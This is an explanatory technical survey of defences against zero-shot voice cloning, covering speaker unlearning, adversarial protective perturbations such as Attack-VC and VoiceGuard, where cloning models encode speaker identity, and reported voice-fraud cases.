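# Speaker unlearning and protective perturbations against zero-shot voice cloning

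## What is zero-shot voice cloning, and at what points can it be stopped?

In zero-shot voice cloning, a text-to-speech model imitates a person's voice from a short recording. The user supplies a text and a *reference clip*, a recording of the target speaker that may last only a few seconds, and the model reads the text in the target's voice. "Zero-shot" means that the target's voice need not have appeared in the model's training data. People use the technique for film dubbing, personalised voice assistants and devices that help people with speech impairments. Fraudsters use it to impersonate relatives and company executives.

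Two kinds of defence try to prevent the imitation itself. *Speaker unlearning* changes the model so that it no longer imitates chosen people. With *protective perturbations*, the speaker adds a small, computed disturbance to a recording before publishing it, so that a model given the recording produces some other voice.

### From a clip to a cloned voice

*De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. A neural network called the *speaker encoder* turns the reference clip into a *speaker embedding*, a list of numbers describing who is speaking. A second network uses the text and the embedding to produce a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech carries at each frequency over time. A third network, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into sound. Some models have no separate speaker encoder and instead treat the clip as the start of a recording to continue.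 This difference matters for both defences.

Leading voice-cloning models need only three seconds of audio, according to *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025). In *RVCBench*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open-source cloning models with clips of different lengths. The clones came closer to the target voice as the clip grew from a few seconds to roughly 8–12 seconds. Beyond that, most of the improvement levelled off, though a few of the stronger models kept improving. A person who keeps everything but one ten-second video off the internet therefore has little protection against cloning.

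An older way to copy a voice is to fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on recordings of the target speaker. This adapts the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to that voice, and it usually requires more audio than zero-shot cloning, as well as some computing power and skill. Zero-shot cloning leaves the weights unchanged and takes the clip as an input, so the same model can copy a different person's voice with the next request.

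If a model learned a voice from its training data, a developer could remove it by deleting that person's recordings and retraining. This does not work for a zero-shot model, which can imitate people who were never in its training data. Kim and colleagues point out that unlearning methods that only cancel the influence of particular training data fall short for the same reason.

Voice conversion is a related technique that takes speech as input instead of text. One person speaks a sentence, and the model keeps the words but replaces the timbre with the target's. Fan and colleagues count both techniques as voice cloning, since both commonly use a speaker embedding taken from the target's audio. A perturbation that corrupts the embedding could in principle hinder either one.

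### How researchers measure a clone

To judge whether a clone sounds like its target, researchers mostly rely on a *verifier*, a speaker-verification model of the kind that some banks use to identify callers. The verifier computes an embedding for each of two recordings and scores how alike they are. The usual score is *speaker similarity* (SIM), the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings *a* and *b*:

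SIM(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

SIM is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The verifier's operator sets a threshold and treats two voices that score above it as the same person.

SIM values from different verifiers cannot be compared. Each verifier has its own design and training data, so the same recordings can score differently under each. In a hypothetical case, two strangers might average 0.05 under one verifier and 0.30 under another. A clone that scores 0.30 would then be a partial success under the first and a complete failure under the second. Scores from a single verifier can be compared, preferably alongside its scores for two genuine recordings of the same person and for recordings of two different people. Figures in the press need the same caution. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice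 and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) cites tests by the security firm McAfee in which three seconds of audio yielded a clone with an "85% match" to the speaker. Such a percentage can't be interpreted without knowing which system produced it and what strangers score on the same scale.

Similarity alone can mislead in another way, because a model that emits noise also scores low. Researchers therefore check the words as well. They run the synthetic speech through a speech recogniser and compute the *word error rate* (WER):

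WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of words that the recogniser substituted, dropped and inserted, and N is the number of words in the intended text. A lower word error rate is better. The third common measure is the *mean opinion score* (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings of how natural the speech sounds, usually from 1 to 5. Some studies use a network to predict these ratings. MOS doesn't measure whose voice it is, so a natural-sounding recording of the wrong person can score very well.

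A protective perturbation succeeds if the clone made from the protected clip has low similarity to the real speaker, while the protected clip itself still sounds normal. Speaker unlearning succeeds if the clones' similarity to the real speaker falls for people the model is supposed to forget and stays high for everyone else, with a low word error rate for both groups.

### Cases of harm, and how common they are

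In May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, took a call from a man who said a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. As Arshad recounts, the man then played what sounded like the daughter crying and apologising. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico while her daughter was at work.

Companies lose far larger sums. In 2024 a Hong Kong finance worker at the British engineering firm Arup paid out about $25.6 million after a video call in which every other participant was a fake. In November 2026 US prosecutors announced charges, not yet tested in court, against three people whom they accuse of taking about $129 million by impersonating executives and lawyers with AI. According to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*, the indictment describes thousands of companies targeted over more than a year and a half, and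 the victims included hospital systems and a bank. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the scheme as using deepfake voice and video.

It is harder to say how common such fraud is. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million. That is around 4% of the year's total cybercrime losses, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* puts at $21 billion. But the AI total covers chatbots and fake profiles as well as voices, and $632 million of it came from investment scams. The FBI ties voice cloning most directly to "distress" scams, in which a caller mimics a loved one in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these. Cloned voices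 are also used in fraudulent payment requests to businesses and in fake celebrity endorsements, which the report counts in other categories.

The true figures are certainly higher, since most victims never complain to a federal agency. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 US adults, estimates that scammers took about $68 billion from 15.1 million adults in 2025, and finds that only 13% of victims reported the scam to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement. According to Arshad's account of the same survey, 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake, but nobody has a good count of voice-cloning fraud on its own. The 12% figure also depends on what victims noticed, and a victim who believed the voice may never learn that it was synthetic.

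### One clip, from publication to phone call

Suppose a teacher posts a twenty-second video about her school, and a stranger later uses it to clone her voice and call her father. Several parties handle the video or the cloned speech along the way, and each controls a different part of the process.

The teacher controls the recording until she uploads it, so she can add a protective perturbation before then. In the notation of Fan and colleagues, she replaces the original recording x with x′ = x + δ, where δ is the perturbation and a fixed budget ε limits its size. Listeners should hear the same person in x′ as in x, but a clone made from x′ should neither sound like her to listeners nor pass as her with a verifier. The attacker has an easier task, because it is enough to fool a listener if the target is a parent, or a verifier if the target is a bank's telephone line. Once the clip is public,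 the teacher cannot change the perturbation in copies that other people have saved. The perturbation also does not protect the older videos she posted without one, or the video her school posted.

The video platform controls which version of the file the public can download. Platforms routinely compress uploads, which may unintentionally weaken a perturbation. A platform could also add perturbations itself, including for users who have never heard of voice cloning.

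Once the stranger has downloaded the clip, nobody else can alter that copy. The next party with any control is whoever runs the cloning model. A developer can apply speaker unlearning, which Kim and colleagues describe as a service that a provider performs after a person opts out. They divide speakers into those the model should stop imitating (*forget speakers*) and those it should still imitate (*retain speakers*). Given a forget speaker's clip, the altered model should still read the text correctly, but in a different voice. That voice should also vary between requests, because an attacker could undo a fixed disguise such as a constant shift in pitch. Given a retain speaker's clip, the model should work as before. Any loss of cloning quality for retain speakers is called *spillover*. The teacher gets this protection only if she knows to ask for it, and the developer needs recordings of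 her to train the model not to imitate her voice.

A company that offers cloning over the internet can also ask for proof of consent. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) found that four of six popular services failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to NBC Miami, those four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) required only a ticked box stating that the speaker had agreed. Resemble AI asked for a live recording, but the testers easily got round this. Descript required the speaker to record a specific consent statement, which was the only somewhat effective safeguard of the six. The services may have changed their rules since.

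The father is the last person in the chain, and he can't control the audio, but he can check the story another way. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that families should agree on a code word, because people lower their guard when a voice resembles one they know. Del Mastro discovered the fraud by phoning her daughter. Software that detects synthetic speech and watermarks that identify it are also used at this stage, after the clone exists.

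### Three kinds of attacker

How well either defence works depends on who the stranger is. The least equipped is a customer of a hosted service, who uploads a clip, types a text and receives audio, but never holds the model and so cannot alter it. Speaker unlearning is strongest here, because the company decides which version of the model handles every request and can also close accounts. However, the stranger can try another company that has not unlearned the teacher's voice. For a protective perturbation, the hosted service is a *black-box* setting, meaning that the teacher cannot inspect the company's model. She has to compute her perturbation against some other model (a *surrogate*) and hope that it also works on the company's.

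Someone who downloads an open-weights model can run it at home, with no consent form and no operator. All 18 of the main systems that Jin and colleagues tested are open-source. If the developer later publishes a version that has unlearned the teacher's voice, this attacker can keep using the old one or try to train the voice back into the new one. Of the two defences, only the perturbation can still hinder the attacker. Open weights also help the protector, because she can download the same model and optimise the perturbation against its internals (the *white-box* setting), though she still has to guess which model the attacker will pick.

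The third attacker processes the clip to remove any perturbation before cloning the voice. Researchers call this *purification*, and an attacker can do it with either hosted or open access. Fan and colleagues describe an attacker who takes clips from social media and does not know which protection the speaker used. A faint artefact in the audio or a poor first clone is enough to suggest that the clip is protected. An attacker who knows the method can design the processing around it, which is called an *adaptive attack*. Purification doesn't help against speaker unlearning, which involves no perturbation. Against protected recordings, the attacker has the advantage of acting later, because the teacher had to choose her perturbation by the day she posted the video, while the attacker can use any tools that exist on the day of the call.

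## Where does a cloning model represent who is speaking?

Both defences have to act on whatever carries the speaker's identity from the reference clip to the finished speech. In some models that is a single vector, but others never compute one, and the identity is spread over many parts of the network. Of the 18 open-source models that Jin and colleagues tested, six generate speech tokens one after another, eight use diffusion, flow matching or a chain of separate modules, and four are hybrids.

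### A single vector for the voice

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, built SV2TTS from a speaker encoder, a synthesiser (the network that predicts the spectrogram) and a vocoder, each trained separately. They trained the encoder on 36 million utterances from 18,000 people, so that embeddings of the same person had a high cosine similarity and embeddings of different people lay far apart. To clone a voice, the encoder cuts the clip into overlapping windows of 0.8 seconds, computes a 256-number embedding for each window and averages the embeddings. The synthesiser attaches this average to its encoding of the text at every time step. Neither the synthesiser nor the vocoder receives the clip, so those 256 numbers are their only information about the target's voice.

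That is enough for a recognisable voice, though in 2018 it wasn't enough for a close copy. On one set of recordings, listeners rated clones of people the model had not seen in training at 3.28 out of 5 for likeness to the target. They gave 4.67 to two genuine recordings of one person and 2.25 to recordings of two people of the same gender. Besides identity, the vector captured some of the target's speaking rate, and the clones sometimes copied the prosody of the clip (its rhythm, stress and melody).

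YourTTS, a later model, follows the same plan. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) compares the model's original embeddings with two replacements, x-vectors and ECAPA-TDNN embeddings. The paper notes that most speaker encoders in zero-shot models were originally made for speaker recognition. A protector therefore has some reason to hope that a freely available encoder resembles the attacker's.

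StyleTTS2 also condenses the voice into a vector, but it adds a step. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) describes a style encoder, which computes a style vector from a recording, and a diffusion module, which learns to produce such vectors itself by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step. To make the model forget certain speakers, Lertpetchpun and colleagues retrained only the diffusion module, hoping to change the voice without damaging other abilities. This partly worked. But when they pushed the vectors hard away from those speakers' voices, the speech made from those speakers' clips became harder to understand, although the text encoder and the decoder had not changed. They suspect that the vectors had left the range of natural speaking styles, so the decoder could no longer use them properly.

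### Codec tokens continued by a language model

Another family of models has no need for a speaker encoder. It relies on a *neural audio codec*, a network that compresses sound into a sequence of discrete symbols called tokens and can rebuild the sound from them. The codec first turns each short slice of audio into a vector *v*. It then approximates *v* with entries from several lists of fixed vectors, called codebooks. As *AURA* (2026) sets out, the usual method (residual vector quantisation) works on whatever the previous codebook left over:

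r₀ = v

cᵢ = the entry of codebook i that lies closest to rᵢ

rᵢ₊₁ = rᵢ − cᵢ

The sum of the chosen entries approximates *v*, and the tokens are the entries' positions in their codebooks. For example, using single numbers instead of vectors, suppose *v* is 7.3 and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10. The closest entry is 5, which leaves 2.3. A second codebook with −2, 0 and 2 contributes 2, and a third with −0.3, 0 and 0.3 contributes 0.3, which leaves nothing. If *v* were 7.1, the first two choices would be the same and the third would be 0.

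VALL-E turns speech into such tokens and trains a language model on them, as Kim and colleagues describe. A language model predicts the next token from the ones before it. To clone a voice, the user supplies the text and the clip, and the model continues the clip's token sequence with new speech. Recordings rarely switch speakers partway through, so the most likely continuation is in the same voice. The speaker's identity is in the clip's tokens, mixed with the words and the background noise, and then in the activations, the numbers that the network's layers compute as they process those tokens. The model has no dedicated place for the speaker's identity.

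### Filling in a masked spectrogram

VoiceBox and F5-TTS both take the voice from the audio surrounding the part they generate. VoiceBox learns to fill in a hidden part of a spectrogram using the text and the audio on either side. For cloning, the clip is the visible part and the new sentence is the hidden part. F5-TTS likewise generates a spectrogram directly from the text and the clip, without a language model.

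They fill the gap by *flow matching*, a method for turning random noise into data. Take a spectrogram of pure noise, X₀, and a real one, X₁. A straight line between them passes through the points

Xₜ = (1 − t) X₀ + t X₁, with t running from 0 to 1,

and the direction of travel along it is always X₁ − X₀. During training, the network receives a point Xₜ, the time t, the text and the visible audio, and predicts this direction. With *m* marking the hidden part and *u* standing for the network's prediction, training minimises the average of

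‖ m ⊙ [ u(Xₜ, t, text, visible audio) − (X₁ − X₀) ] ‖²

where ⊙ means that only the hidden part counts. (VoiceBox's own formula also leaves a trace of noise at the end of the path.) When the model generates speech there is no X₁ to aim for. It starts from fresh noise and takes a number of small steps in the directions that the network predicts.

Given only text, VoiceBox generates speech in a voice that varies with the starting noise. Kim and colleagues use this in Teacher-Guided Unlearning, which retrains a model to produce a random voice when given a clip of a speaker it should forget.

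### Hybrids

In *CosyVoice 2* (Du, Wang et al., 2024), a language model turns the text into speech tokens that represent mainly what is said, at 25 tokens per second. A flow-matching model then turns those tokens into a spectrogram and adds the timbre, the tone colour of the voice. The flow-matching model receives the clip's speaker embedding and spectrogram, while the language model receives the clip's speech tokens, from which it imitates accent, emotion and prosody.

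The previous version of CosyVoice also gave the embedding to the language model. When Du and colleagues removed it from the language model's input, the word error rate on an English test set fell from 4.57% to 3.81%, and speaker similarity barely changed, from 0.730 to 0.740. They conclude that the flow-matching model supplies most of the speaker's identity. They think the error rate fell because the embedding also contained information about language and manner of speaking, which interfered with the language model.

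*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of the model. The 25 Hz version is a hybrid of this kind and renders its tokens by flow matching. The 12 Hz version is not a hybrid. It produces 16 layers of codec tokens and rebuilds the sound with a small convolutional network. No later stage adds the timbre, so the tokens have to carry it. Users can clone a voice from a speaker embedding or by giving the model the clip and its transcript to continue. The second method preserves prosody better. The Qwen team trained the speaker encoder together with the language model instead of taking one from speaker recognition, so there is less reason to expect it to resemble a standard encoder.

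### Which tokens hold the voice

Researchers disagree about where codec tokens hold the speaker's identity. *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics* (Lee, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a general assumption that the early codebook layers capture coarse properties, including identity, and the later ones fine detail. *AURA* cites nearly the opposite finding for speech codecs, with mainly content in the early layers and speaker characteristics in the deeper ones. Part of the conflict comes from how each codec is trained. SpeechTokenizer's first layer, for example, was trained to match HuBERT, a speech model whose features follow the sounds of the words, so the other layers encode the voice.

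Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025), in *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, tested where SpeechTokenizer represents the speaker, using 720 recordings of 24 speakers. They averaged its token vectors over each recording and plotted the averages in two dimensions. The recordings barely grouped by speaker in the first layer, grouped clearly in the fourth, and grouped more loosely in the eighth and final layer. Sadok and colleagues also found linguistic content in the later layers, even in Mimi, a codec designed to keep it out of them. They conclude that content, pitch and identity are entangled in the tokens. Even so, they were able to train a network to replace one speaker's identity with another's while keeping the other attributes, and its output had a similarity of up to 0.74 to the new speaker.

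Lee and colleagues rebuilt recordings from only the first few codebooks of 17 codecs and tested whether automatic classifiers still gave the same results for the speaker's sex, age, accent and other traits as they had for the originals. Preserving the speaker's sex took the fewest codebooks, accent took more, and age and voice quality (such as whether a voice is nasal or husky) took the most. People recognise a voice by several such traits together, so one layer is unlikely to contain everything that identifies a speaker. However, the classifiers measured traits, not individual identity, so we can't tell from this result which layer distinguishes one husky-voiced woman from another.

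Developers have also deliberately tried to separate timbre from content. The codec in *Exploring Disentangled Neural Speech Codecs from Self-Supervised Representations* (2025) subtracts an estimate of the phonetic content from a recording's representation, then uses the mean and spread of the remainder over the whole recording as the speaker vector. This method assumes that identity stays constant while words and melody change. But in a short clip, the speaker's mood and the room acoustics may also stay constant, so they could end up in the same vector.

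CosyVoice 2 provides the clearest evidence that speech tokens can be separated from speaker identity. Du and colleagues compared the internal representation of its tokeniser, which was trained for speech recognition, before and after the values are rounded into tokens. Recordings by three speakers were visibly different before rounding and almost indistinguishable afterwards, and a classifier trained to identify speakers from the tokens failed to learn. Some trace of the speaker may still remain, since this was only one classifier and the tokens carry enough accent and prosody for the language model to imitate. Tokenisers also differ in how much speaker information they might keep. The Qwen team deliberately added acoustic information to its 25 Hz tokens, and speech recognition from them got worse, with the error rate on one English test set rising from 7.5% to 10.4%.

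### Finding the voice and changing it

For unlearning, the activations inside the model matter more than the tokens. Researchers often study them with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict the speaker from one layer's activations. *Efficient Emotion and Speaker Adaptation in LLM-Based TTS via Characteristic-Specific Partial Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a related method to choose which layers to retrain. It measures how much each layer helps a speaker classifier, on the assumption that layers that help more have more control over the voice.

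A probe can identify the speaker from a layer's activations even when editing those activations doesn't switch the output to another speaker's voice. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Controllability*, tested this on VoxCPM2, a model that uses continuous vectors instead of codec tokens. They formed 60 ordered source-target pairs from 30 speakers. For each pair, they took the difference between the activations that the two speakers' clips produced, added it to the source's activations, and measured which speaker the resulting speech was more similar to. In the first layer of one of the model's two language-model stages, the edit made the speech more similar to the target in all 60 pairs. In the last of that stage's eight layers, it did so in none, even though a probe there identified the speaker with 97% accuracy.

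The layer mattered because the edits changed the activations at the positions of the reference clip, and later layers must pass information from those positions to the final position, which feeds the part that generates the sound. After the last layer, a probe can still find the speaker's identity, but nothing downstream uses it. The direction of the edit also mattered. In the first layer, changes of equal size in random directions reached the target in at most one pair of 60. Listeners who compared the edited speech with an unused recording of the target preferred the first-layer edit to the last-layer edit in 76% of trials.

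Zheng and colleagues then tried dots.tts, which sends a speaker embedding (an x-vector) directly to its sound-generating part, alongside the language model's output. Switching off the x-vector cut the similarity to the source speaker from 0.849 to 0.006. Edits to the language model lowered it by 0.197 at most and never moved the voice towards the target. This model therefore needs the x-vector to copy a voice, but the experiment does not show that the x-vector is enough on its own, since the language model still received the clip.

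Flow-matching models run the same layers at every generation step, so how they represent the speaker can vary by step as well as by layer. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Layer Adaptive Alignment for Speaker Similarity in Flow-Matching Based Zero-Shot TTS*, compared the activations of such a model with embeddings from a speaker encoder. The match was strongest in the early steps, when the spectrogram is still mostly noise, and weak in the final layers. Zheng and colleagues' result implies that this evidence, like a probe's, cannot by itself show where an edit would work. Li and colleagues also trained models with an extra objective, weighted by layer and step, that pulled the activations towards the speaker embedding. In a model without a language model, similarity rose from 0.398 to 0.458, so the activations they measured do at least influence the voice.

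Some evidence suggests that parts of a voice have their own directions. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a method that breaks activations down into many simpler features. In one layer, the researchers found audio features for gender, accent cues and individual speech sounds. An automatic test of these features' labels scored 0.653, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the labels are only a rough guide.

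### What each defence takes for granted

A protector who computes a perturbation against one speaker encoder assumes that the attacker's model gets the voice through a similar encoder. This is plausible for SV2TTS and YourTTS. But CosyVoice 2 also gets the voice from the clip's spectrogram and speech tokens, which a perturbation that corrupts the embedding may leave almost intact. The experiment with dots.tts suggests that a direct embedding can dominate, but the same can't be assumed of CosyVoice 2, because Du and colleagues tested its language model and not the two inputs to its flow-matching model. With Qwen3-TTS, the attacker can switch from the embedding to the other cloning method.

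In models without a speaker encoder, such as VALL-E, the perturbation has to change the clip's tokens or how the language model continues them. Rounding cancels some small changes, since a vector that moves only slightly keeps the same first token. But as the example with 7.3 and 7.1 showed, the later tokens can still change, and in SpeechTokenizer these hold most of the voice. A protector may therefore be able to disturb the voice but not the words, though they would have to optimise the perturbation for a particular codec.

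Retraining depends on the model's ability to tell a forget speaker's clip from everyone else's. The user doesn't supply a name, so the model has to recognise the person from the audio, including in recordings not used in unlearning. The probes of VoxCPM2 are encouraging, with at least 94% accuracy at the clip's positions in every layer tested. But they chose among only 30 speakers, and a public service would have to separate a forget speaker from millions of people, some of whom sound much alike. Even if the model recognises the speaker, an update that removes that voice can also disturb content or other voices, because current models have no separate module for identity, as Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*. They therefore limit each update to the weights that matter most for that speaker.

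Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, on the assumption that speaker identity lies along a removable direction. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) relies on this assumption in TruS, a steering method for F5-TTS that lowers speaker similarity while largely preserving emotion. The VoxCPM2 results support the assumption for early layers. That test was harder than a defender's task, because the edit had to produce a particular other voice, whereas a defender only needs to remove the original one. Even changes at right angles to the source–target direction lowered similarity to the source by 0.195. In dots.tts, however, the strongest edits to the language model left the x-vector untouched and garbled the speech, with a word error rate of 47.5%. Steering such a model would also require changing the x-vector.

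| Design | Where identity is | Defence that acts there | What the defence assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker embedding (SV2TTS, YourTTS) | One vector from a speaker encoder | Perturbation that shifts the vector | The attacker's encoder resembles the surrogate |
| Style vector (StyleTTS2) | A vector that also carries speaking style | Retraining of the diffusion module | The module can tell forget speakers' clips from others |
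| Codec-token prompt (VALL-E) | The clip's tokens, then the language model's activations | Perturbation that changes the tokens | The attacker's codec resembles the surrogate |
| Masked spectrogram (VoiceBox, F5-TTS) | The visible audio, then activations that vary by layer and step | Retraining or steering | For retraining, the model can recognise the speaker; for steering, identity lies along a removable direction |
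| Language model with flow matching (CosyVoice 2) | Mainly the flow-matching model's inputs; accent and prosody also in the speech tokens | Perturbation of the embedding and the spectrogram, or changes to the flow-matching model | No other route restores the voice |
| Language model with multi-layer tokens (Qwen3-TTS, 12 Hz) | A speaker embedding or the clip's tokens, then the tokens that the model generates | Perturbation that works on both inputs, or retraining of the language model | The protection holds whichever input the attacker chooses |

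## How can a small change to a recording mislead a speaker encoder?

A speaker encoder is a fixed function, so the same recording always gives the same embedding. Anyone with a copy of the encoder can calculate how each instant of a recording affects the embedding, and look for a change that listeners barely notice but moves the embedding a long way. Researchers call a recording altered this way an *adversarial example*. They first used adversarial examples to attack speech recognisers and speaker-verification systems, and later to protect people from voice cloning.

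### The optimisation problem

Let E(x) be the embedding of a recording x, and let D be a distance between two embeddings, such as 1 − SIM. An *untargeted* perturbation δ moves the embedding away from its original position:

maximise D(E(x + δ), E(x))

A *targeted* one moves it towards the embedding of a recording y by someone else:

minimise D(E(x + δ), E(y))

Either way, the protector limits the size of the change:

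|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

The samples are the numbers that make up a digital recording, usually between −1 and 1. Without the limit on the size of the change, the problem would be trivial, because the protector could drown out the speech with noise.

The untargeted problem has more solutions, but some of them are embeddings that no human voice would produce. *AntiFake* (Yu, Zhai and Zhang, 2023) warns that a cloning model given an extreme embedding may output silence or whistling, which would alert the attacker. Targeting a real voice makes a natural-sounding clone more likely but may require a larger perturbation.

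Neither formula includes the cloned speech. Xu (2026), in *Silence-the-Mimic*, formulates the full goal as minimising a verifier's score for speech cloned from the protected recording. Optimising this directly would mean running the whole cloning model in every round, which is slow, and often infeasible for models that generate speech token by token. Most protectors therefore optimise the embedding and rely on the clone's voice changing with it.

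### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to solve such a problem is *projected gradient descent*, which improves the perturbation in many small rounds. For a targeted perturbation it works as follows:

1. Set δ to zero or to small random values.
2. Run x + δ through the encoder and compute the distance D to the target embedding.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which D would change if each sample rose slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that developers use to train neural networks, finds this for all the samples in one pass.
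4. Move every sample a small step η in the direction that lowers D: δᵢ ← δᵢ − η · sign(∂D/∂δᵢ).
5. Reset any δᵢ above ε to ε, and any below −ε to −ε. This is the projection.
6. Repeat from step 2 until D stops falling or a set number of rounds has passed.

The protector changes the recording and keeps the network's weights fixed, the reverse of ordinary training. For an untargeted perturbation, the protector adds the gradient step instead of subtracting it. The perturbation δ has to start from random values because at δ = 0 the distance from the original embedding is already at its minimum, so the gradient gives no direction to move in.

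*Adversarial Speech for Voice Privacy Protection from Personalized Speech Generation* applies a closely related procedure, the iterative fast gradient sign method, to the speaker encoder of YourTTS. YourTTS then no longer produced the target speaker's voice. Other methods keep the loop but replace some of its steps. Several use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each value. Some write the perturbation as δ = ε · tanh(w) and optimise w instead. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the perturbation cannot exceed the limit, and step 5 becomes unnecessary.

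### Why tiny changes add up

One second of speech at the common rate of 16 kHz has 16,000 samples. Suppose an imaginary encoder outputs a single score, a weighted sum of the samples:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆₀₀₀x₁₆₀₀₀

All the weights are equal in size, but some are positive and some negative. Their squares add up to 1, so each has a size of 1/√16,000, or about 0.0079.

The protector now raises every sample that has a positive weight by 0.002 and lowers every other sample by 0.002. All 16,000 changes push the score up, and together they move it by

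16,000 × 0.002 × 0.0079 ≈ 0.25

If the protector instead tosses a coin for each sample to decide between raising and lowering it, most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift is then only

0.002 × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₆₀₀₀²) = 0.002

Both perturbations have the same energy, but the first moves the score about 126 times as far. Random changes would each have to be about 0.25 to have the same effect, and would drown out speech whose samples are typically around 0.1 in size. If that speech is unrelated to the weights, its own score is only around 0.1, so a shift of 0.25 outweighs it.

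In this example, the gradient is the same everywhere because it is just the weights. With a step of 0.0005, projected gradient descent would reach the limit of 0.002 in four rounds. A real encoder is not linear, so its gradient changes with the recording and the protector has to recompute it after each step. This is why real methods need dozens to thousands of rounds. Over a short distance, though, a real encoder behaves almost like a weighted sum, so small changes add up in the same way.

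Real perturbations are often much larger than 0.002. When Jin and colleagues compared protection methods with random noise, they gave the noise a standard deviation of about 0.031, a level they considered similar to that of the adversarial methods. That is nearly a third as large as speech with a typical sample value of 0.1. A perturbation of that size is easy to hear unless the protector shapes it to fit the speech.

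### Attack-VC and the damage it did

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Your Voice*, reported the first known use of adversarial examples against voice conversion. Their method, now known as Attack-VC, combines a pull towards another speaker with a weaker push away from the original:

minimise D(E(x + δ), E(y)) − λ D(E(x + δ), E(x)), with λ = 0.1

They perturbed the spectrogram rather than the waveform, over 1,500 rounds, and used a vocoder to turn the result back into sound. Besides this "embedding attack", they tried two others, one targeting the spectrogram that the conversion model produced and one targeting the embedding of that output. The embedding attack was the most efficient because it needed only the speaker encoder. It was also the only one that worked well on both models they tested, AutoVC and an earlier system by Chou and colleagues.

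The test used 100 recordings whose clones a verifier had accepted before protection was added. After protection, the verifier still matched nearly all the recordings to their speakers but accepted far fewer of the clones. This held only for a narrow range of ε, the limit on the size of the change. Once ε reached 0.1 on the spectrogram's scale, the protected recordings increasingly failed to match the speaker.

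Huang and colleagues also asked people to compare the voices. For the Chou model, listeners were certain in 70–78% of their answers that a protected recording came from the original speaker, and in 41–58% that its clone came from someone else. The AutoVC results are harder to interpret, because listeners accepted even the unprotected clones as the same person in only about 27% of their answers.

In *Hello, It's Me*, Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021) then tested Attack-VC independently on AutoVC and SV2TTS. They protected recordings of 20 speakers, using each of the other 19 as a target in turn. The original objective made the protected speech sound inhuman, so they added a penalty on the size of the perturbation. The defence blocked cloning, with verifiers recognising the intended speaker in fewer than 35% of clones. But the verifiers also recognised the speaker in at most 55% of the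 protected recordings, and the distortion was still clearly audible, so the defence fails people who want to post a video and still sound like themselves.

The two studies got different results for how well a protected recording keeps the speaker's identity, even though both used the verifier Resemblyzer. One possible reason is that Wenger and colleagues gave the push away from the original speaker the same weight as the pull towards the target, while Huang and colleagues gave the push a tenth of that weight. Wenger and colleagues suggested hiding the perturbation acoustically, as researchers had already done in attacks on speech recognition.

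### Hiding the change under the speech

*Auditory masking* occurs when a loud sound makes a quieter one inaudible because the two are close in frequency and time. Speech has strong peaks at some frequencies, so a perturbation near those peaks can stay inaudible at a much higher volume than one in a silent gap.

A psychoacoustic model estimates how loud a sound can be at each frequency before it becomes audible. *Voice Guard* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes the calculation in three steps. First, the model finds the peaks in the spectrum that are strong enough to mask other sounds, meaning those that exceed the threshold of hearing in silence and are the strongest among nearby frequencies. Next, it calculates how far each peak's masking spreads. Finally, it combines the effects of all the peaks with the threshold in silence to obtain a *masking threshold* for every frequency.

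The masking spreads further upwards in frequency than downwards. By Li and colleagues' formulas, the threshold around a 70-decibel peak at 1,000 Hz falls by about 16 decibels between the peak and roughly 1,170 Hz, but by 27 decibels between the peak and roughly 850 Hz. The louder the peak, the more slowly the threshold falls above it.

VoiceGuard was the first defence against voice conversion to use such a model, and it works in two stages. The first stage runs 3,000 rounds of optimisation to find a perturbation that moves the embedding strongly, regardless of how it sounds. The second adds a penalty for every frequency at which the perturbation exceeds the masking threshold. VoiceGuard repeats this second stage with different penalty weights to find the largest weight at which the protection still works.

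Li and colleagues also moved the perturbation from the spectrogram to the waveform. Attack-VC's vocoder loses some detail when it rebuilds the sound, which weakens a finely tuned perturbation. To optimise the waveform directly, they wrote a version of the spectrogram calculation that lets gradients pass back to the individual samples.

In a comparison on AdaIN-VC, a voice conversion model, a classifier identified the right speaker in 99% of the recordings protected by VoiceGuard and 76–90% of those protected by Attack-VC's three variants. It still identified that speaker in 13% of the clones made from VoiceGuard's recordings and 20–29% of those made from Attack-VC's.

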